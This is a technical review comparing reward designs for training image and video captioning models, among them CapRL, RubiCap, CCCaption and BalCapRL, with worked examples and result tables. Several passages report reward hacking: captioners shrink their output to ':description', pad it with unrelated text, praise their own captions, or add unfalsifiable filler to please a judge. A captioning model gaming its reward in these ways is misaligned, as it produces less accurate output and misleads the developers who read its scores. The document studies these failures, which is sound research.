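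Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums of rewards can't represent every human preference. They argue that averaging helps even when the user's reward isn't a weighted sum, citing averages of the BLEU-1 and ROUGE captioners as evidence. On metrics left out of training, these averages did better than a straight line between the two specialists' scores would predict.

A compromise between BLEU-1 and ROUGE also tends to do well on related metrics. Models trained on mixtures of the two rewards produced similar curves, so this isn't specific to averaging weights.

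It is also weak evidence about human preferences, since the metrics left out of training were automatic scores such as BLEU-2. In Berger and colleagues' grouping, all four versions of BLEU are in the same group as ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr. The error illustration shows why this matters. Suppose a caption averages 3 on two training metrics, and the errors of these two and a third metric all have correlations of 0.8 with one another. The expected score on the third metric is then

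$$\frac{1+0.8}{1+0.9}\times 3 = 2.84,$$

although the expected quality is only 1.58. The third metric would seem to confirm almost the whole score because it shares the errors of the other two. If all the errors were independent, its expected score would be 2.0, the same as the expected quality.

Human ratings would be a better test, but Rame and colleagues report none for their captions. Raters could compare captions of the same images from the starting model, the BLEU-1 specialist, the ROUGE specialist and the model made by averaging the two specialists' weights. They might see little difference, because the two specialists had similar scores. Captioners trained on less similar rewards, such as CIDEr and CLIPScore, would give raters larger differences to judge, but their weights might differ too much to average well.

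## Do the trade-offs persist for long captions scored by language models?

The trade-offs persist, but they are now mainly between covering more of the image, avoiding false statements and writing readable prose. Training for coverage alone tends to produce longer captions with more mistakes or clumsier text. Combining several rewards reduces these trade-offs but doesn't eliminate them.

### Word overlap on a paragraph

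The longer a caption is, the less a single mistake affects its word-overlap score. A 100-word caption that matches its reference exactly, except for saying "blue" instead of "red" in the middle, still gets 0.974 on BLEU-4 and 0.99 on ROUGE-L. Another caption could describe the scene without a mistake and score far lower because it uses different words, which is much more likely in a paragraph than in a sentence. CIDEr-D also penalizes differences in length, so a caption that is 20 words too long loses almost all of its score, even if the reference has 100 words.

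### Precision and recall of claims

Many current rewards therefore count claims instead of words. A language model splits the caption into short factual claims, such as "there is a dog" and "the dog is brown", and does the same with a reference caption. A model that can see the image then checks the caption's claims. The two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the caption that the image supports}}{\text{all claims in the caption}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reference claims that the caption covers}}{\text{all reference claims}}.$$

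SPICE works similarly, but it uses a parser and checks the caption only against the references. With the language-model scoring, a correct detail that the reference omits still counts toward precision.

Suppose a reference contains 25 claims. A cautious caption makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true and 8 are in the reference. The captioner could also add doubtful claims. Half of these are true, and all the true ones are in the reference.

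| Doubtful claims added | True claims | Reference claims covered | Precision | Recall | Sum | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 11 of 14 | 10 of 25 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 25 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 19 of 30 | 18 of 25 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.67 |

Each row has higher recall and lower precision than the one above, so none dominates another. The sum first falls and then rises because a false claim lowers precision a lot in a short caption but only slightly in a long one, while each newly covered reference claim always adds 1/25 to recall. Training on the sum could therefore push a captioner toward very short or very long captions, depending on which captions it samples. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from the start as the doubtful claims are added.

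*FLORA* (Leng, Man et al., 2026) trains a captioner for robot videos with a reward closely related to F1. The reward is $2M/(R+M+F)$, where $R$ is the amount of content in the reference, $M$ is the amount the caption covers and $F$ is a penalty for factual errors. If every claim counts as 1, this reward also rises from 0.47 to 0.67 in the example.

FeedQuill, from 2025, was an early captioning system to use claim-level precision and recall. According to Ye and colleagues, it needs two separately trained reward models to check the claims. It raised the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, from 23.0 to 34.5 on DCScore, which tests correctness and completeness against captions written by people. Ye and colleagues could not measure how the model's other scores changed because FeedQuill's developers did not release the trained model.

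### Rewarding captions that answer questions

A reward can also measure what a reader learns from the caption. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a caption to a language model that can't see the image and asks it multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share of correct answers. If the question is about the color of a frisbee, the caption has to mention the color.

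Xing and colleagues used a large vision-language model to write the questions. They had a smaller one answer each question with and without the image, and kept only the questions it got right with the image and wrong without it. They also shuffled the answer options every time, because language models tend to pick options in certain positions.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on about 75,000 images. When they used its captions to answer questions from eleven benchmarks, the average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching the 72-billion-parameter model in the same series. However, this test measures the same thing that the training rewarded. Neither penalizes a false statement unless it leads to a wrong answer, and neither measures how well the text reads. *CCCaption* reports that with an unconstrained reward of this kind, the reward kept rising late in training while the captions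 became markedly less correct.

A follow-up paper, *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to video. It added a length reward, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. Without this reward, more than 30 percent of the captions in training became so long that the program cut them off. These limits prevent only extreme length, since a few hundred tokens are already a long caption for most photographs.

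Their video results show the same pattern as the worked example. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute part of the lost precision to correct details that the references don't mention. That probably explains some of it, but precision also fell on Dream-1K, where they used denser references and accepted plausible details that the original references lacked.

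The evidence for images is less clear. On one benchmark, the trained 3B model's coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and its factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. In *CCCaption*'s tests, CapRL scored 66.9 for correctness, compared with 67.8 for its starting model. The changes in factuality and correctness are each about 1 point, so the large gain in coverage came with little overall change in correctness.

### Overall scores and checklists

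Asking a language model for an overall grade is the simplest way to use it as a judge, but captioners quickly learn to exploit the grade. Xing and colleagues tried two judges. One was trained mostly on short captions and graded them higher, so the captions shrank until the captioner wrote only ":description". The other gave long answers higher grades, and the captioner padded its text with material unrelated to the image. Its captions still allowed slightly more questions to be answered than the untrained model's (42.5 compared with 39.9).

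Huang and colleagues saw another failure when a judge graded each caption from 0 to 10 relative to a reference. Their smaller captioners learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. In CapArena-style comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, one of these captioners won only 7.8 percent of its comparisons with its starting model.

Their alternative, RubiCap, replaces the grade with a checklist for each image. Five vision-language models describe the picture, and a detail counts as established if at least three of them mention it. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares these descriptions with the caption from the model in training and turns each of that caption's failings into a yes-or-no criterion. For example, a criterion may ask whether the caption mentions the inscription "24 CARROT CAKE". Minor, important and critical criteria have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the reward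 is

$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m \hat{y}_m}{\sum_m w_m},$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is 1 if the caption meets criterion $m$ and 0 otherwise. A caption that meets the minor and the important criterion but fails the critical one gets 3/6, or 0.5.

A specific criterion is harder to satisfy with praise or padding. But the language model that applies the checklist is not given the image, so an invented detail lowers the reward only if a criterion covers it. RubiCap had a higher win rate against the starting model than captioners trained on ROUGE-L, on overall grades or directly on reference captions.

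### Completeness and correctness in CCCaption

*CCCaption* combines a question-based reward for completeness with a direct penalty for false claims. The completeness reward is the share of questions about the image that a judge can answer from the caption. Four vision-language models wrote about ten questions for each of 44,000 images, and a program removed questions that added little variety. For the correctness reward, a model splits the caption into at most five statements, and a judge with access to the image scores each between 0 and 1. When the caption is a long paragraph, each statement has to cover several claims or some claims go unchecked.

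The total reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{comp}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{corr}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

Completeness gets only 5 percent of the weight because, according to the paper, false claims are rare. If most claims are true, correctness varies little between captions. If two captions differ by 0.4 in completeness and 0.02 in correctness, the weighted differences are 0.020 and 0.019, so the two rewards have about equal influence.

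The paper trained Qwen3-VL-2B and tested what happens when one reward is missing. These are the results for charts (ChartQA) and for images containing text (OCRBench):

| Training | Charts, questions answered | Charts, correctness | Text images, questions answered | Text images, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
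| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

The model trained on both rewards dominates the untrained model and the one trained only on completeness. The correctness-only model has the highest correctness on both datasets, but it scores 15 points lower than the combined model on answering questions about text images. Training on completeness alone also lowered this score, which it was meant to raise, so these differences don't come only from a trade-off between the rewards.

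For the completeness reward, the program also picks a question more often if the sampled captions differ in whether they answer it. If every caption answers a question, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. Without this method, the combined model answered 52.4 percent of the questions on text images instead of 55.3 percent.

The gains are modest across all nine benchmarks for each measure. The share of questions answered rose from 50.1 to 52.8 percent, and correctness rose only from 70.2 to 70.6. One reason may be that the judge for correctness is Qwen3-VL-2B, the model that training started from. If the captioner misreads part of an image, the judge is likely to misread it too.

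### Three rewards in BalCapRL

Ye and colleagues, at Apple, also reward the quality of the prose. Their system, BalCapRL, uses three scores between 0 and 1:

1. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are true and that a person could point to in the image.
2. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the caption states or implies.
3. The linguistic score is the average of a language model's grades for clarity, fluency and coherence.

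GPT-4o-mini does the splitting and checking. GPT-5-mini wrote the reference captions for about 90,000 images. The program combines the three scores with GDPO, which normalizes each one separately.

The pointing rule targets fluent filler. "A brown dog on the beach, creating a sense of freedom" makes four claims, and nobody can point to the sense of freedom, so precision is 3/4. Claims about a car, a red door or a position on the left of the picture pass. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also rejects true statements that would help a reader, such as that the people in a picture are happy or are a family.

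The length rule compares the caption with the reference. With $\rho$ for the caption's length in tokens divided by the reference's,

$$\tilde{R}_{\text{ling}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{ling}} & \text{if } 0.5 \le \rho \le 2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the reference has 200 tokens, a caption keeps its linguistic score only if it has 100 to 400 tokens. The range has both a lower and an upper limit because a captioner can protect precision by writing too little or raise recall by writing too much. A penalty that grew with the difference in length would pull captions toward the reference's length early in training, which Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid.

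The paper compares BalCapRL with two earlier systems, all three starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CaptionQA measures how many questions a model can answer from the caption. CapArena uses a language model to compare captions with those of other systems, and a negative score means more losses than wins. The last column is the average caption length on CapArena, but the paper doesn't give the unit.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
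|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | **82.6** | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | **50.8** | 75.0 | **−3.8** | 175 |

BalCapRL dominates the starting model and RubiCap on the three quality measures. But CapRL scores 7.6 points higher than BalCapRL on CaptionQA, so both models are on the front. CapRL's captions are about three times as long as the starting model's, and they lose more CapArena comparisons. A developer could reasonably prefer CapRL for captions that feed a question-answering system, but would probably choose BalCapRL for captions that people will read.

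With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BalCapRL scored higher than RubiCap on all three measures, and RubiCap scored higher than the starting model on all three. CapRL was not available at that size. Training a captioner on a better reward can therefore raise several kinds of score at once, at least when the starting model has room to improve.

### Removing one part at a time

Ye and colleagues then removed parts of BalCapRL in turn. These models all weight the remaining rewards equally, whereas the BalCapRL model in the previous table gave precision a third of the weight of the other two rewards.

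| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No linguistic reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Older references from GPT-4V | 46.8 | 73.6 | −17.3 | 152 |
| Standard GRPO | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

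The model trained without the linguistic reward is the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because everything else about its training stayed the same. It beat the complete version on DCScore and CaptionQA but did much worse on CapArena, and its captions were nearly twice as long. It resembles CapRL in this respect. But the length rule works only through the linguistic reward, so removing that reward also removed the limit on length. We therefore can't tell whether the lower CapArena score was due to the prose or just the length.

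Without the precision reward, DCScore fell by 11 points but the CapArena score hardly changed. The CapArena judge apparently didn't penalize the errors much, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

Without the pointing rule, the captioner filled its text with remarks that no image could prove false. Its caption for a photograph of three stone blocks included praise for their balance and harmony and a claim that the picture evokes calm. The captioner scored below the untrained model on all three measures.

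Recall mattered least, since dropping it changed DCScore and CaptionQA by at most 0.2 points. Using the older references lowered both scores by more, so poor references can do more harm than having none.

Standard GRPO did surprisingly badly, with all three scores falling below the starting model's. Ye and colleagues attribute this to adding the rewards before normalizing them, but they don't report trying other reward weights for standard GRPO, which might have reduced the drop.

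### Controlling length

Varying the length rule traces a front without changing the rewards' weights. In this table, the lower limit is always half the reference's length, and the upper limit is a multiple of it:

| Upper limit | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| 4 | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |
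| 5 | 54.8 | 75.5 | −72.0 | 355 |
| 6 | 54.5 | 75.8 | −36.7 | 280 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 2 improved DCScore by 5.9 points and lowered CapArena by only 1.3. Raising it from 2 to 4 improved DCScore by another 3.4 but lowered CapArena by 35. Most of the useful detail therefore fits into captions of moderate length. The models with limits of 3 and 5 are not on the front, because the one with a limit of 4 does at least as well on every measure. The model with a limit of 6 wrote shorter captions than those with limits of 3 to 5, which suggests that chance differences between runs affected these results.

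The lower limit is just as necessary. When Ye and colleagues set it to zero and the upper limit to 3, the average length fell to 80 and DCScore fell to 39.4, below the starting model's 43.3. Removing the rule had nearly the same effect. In the worked example, the first few doubtful claims also lowered the sum of precision and recall, so a captioner that starts with cautious captions may learn to stay cautious.

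A penalty proportional to the distance outside the allowed range gave a DCScore of 52.7, slightly above the 52.0 for the all-or-nothing rule. But its captions were shorter, with an average length of 90, and scored lower on CaptionQA (72.7) and CapArena (−33.0).

### How far to trust the comparisons

Small differences in these CapArena scores mean little. The complete version of BalCapRL scores −12.0 in the component-removal test and −19.0 in the length-rule test, with the same DCScore and average length in both. If this is the same model scored twice, CapArena scores can vary by 7 points from noise alone. That would be enough to explain the effect of removing the recall reward, but not the 39-point drop from removing the linguistic reward.

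Ye and colleagues also appear to have chosen the weights using the benchmarks they report. Precision weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the other two weights fixed at 0.3, gave CapArena scores of −3.8, −5.8, −12.0 and −10.0. The main results use 0.1, which scored highest. BalCapRL would still be well ahead of CapRL on CapArena with any of the four weights, but its reported score is probably slightly too high.

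Language models supply the training rewards and judge most of the results. In BalCapRL, GPT-5-mini also writes the references, so recall rewards a captioner for mentioning whatever GPT-5-mini tends to mention. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with two newer judges during training changed the 3B model's scores by at most 2.5 points on CapArena and 0.9 on the other measures. This makes it less likely that the captioner only learned the quirks of one judge, but all three judges come from OpenAI and may share some preferences. DCScore, which uses human references, gives somewhat more independent support.

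The printed examples are also less favorable to BalCapRL than its scores. For a picture of a carved pumpkin, CapRL's caption is a numbered list that speculates about a shopping basket and breaks off before the end. BalCapRL's caption is shorter and easier to read, but it mistakes the triangular eye for a nose and says the lighting "creates a dramatic effect", the kind of remark the pointing rule should discourage. For a photograph of a statue, both captions describe a stone hand as wearing gloves.

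Each paper ran its own tests of rival methods, and its own method scored higher on most of its measures. Huang and colleagues found large improvements from RubiCap at the 3B size, while Ye and colleagues found that the released RubiCap-3B barely differed from its starting model. The results conflict even more for CapRL. *CCCaption* also ran CapArena, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, and CapRL scored 17.6 while its starting model scored −6.9. Ye and colleagues found a drop from −34.0 to −50.6 for the same pair. A judge biased toward long, structured answers would score CapRL higher, which could explain the reversal. Both results come from model judges, so they don't settle whether people would prefer CapRL's captions to the shorter ones from its starting model.
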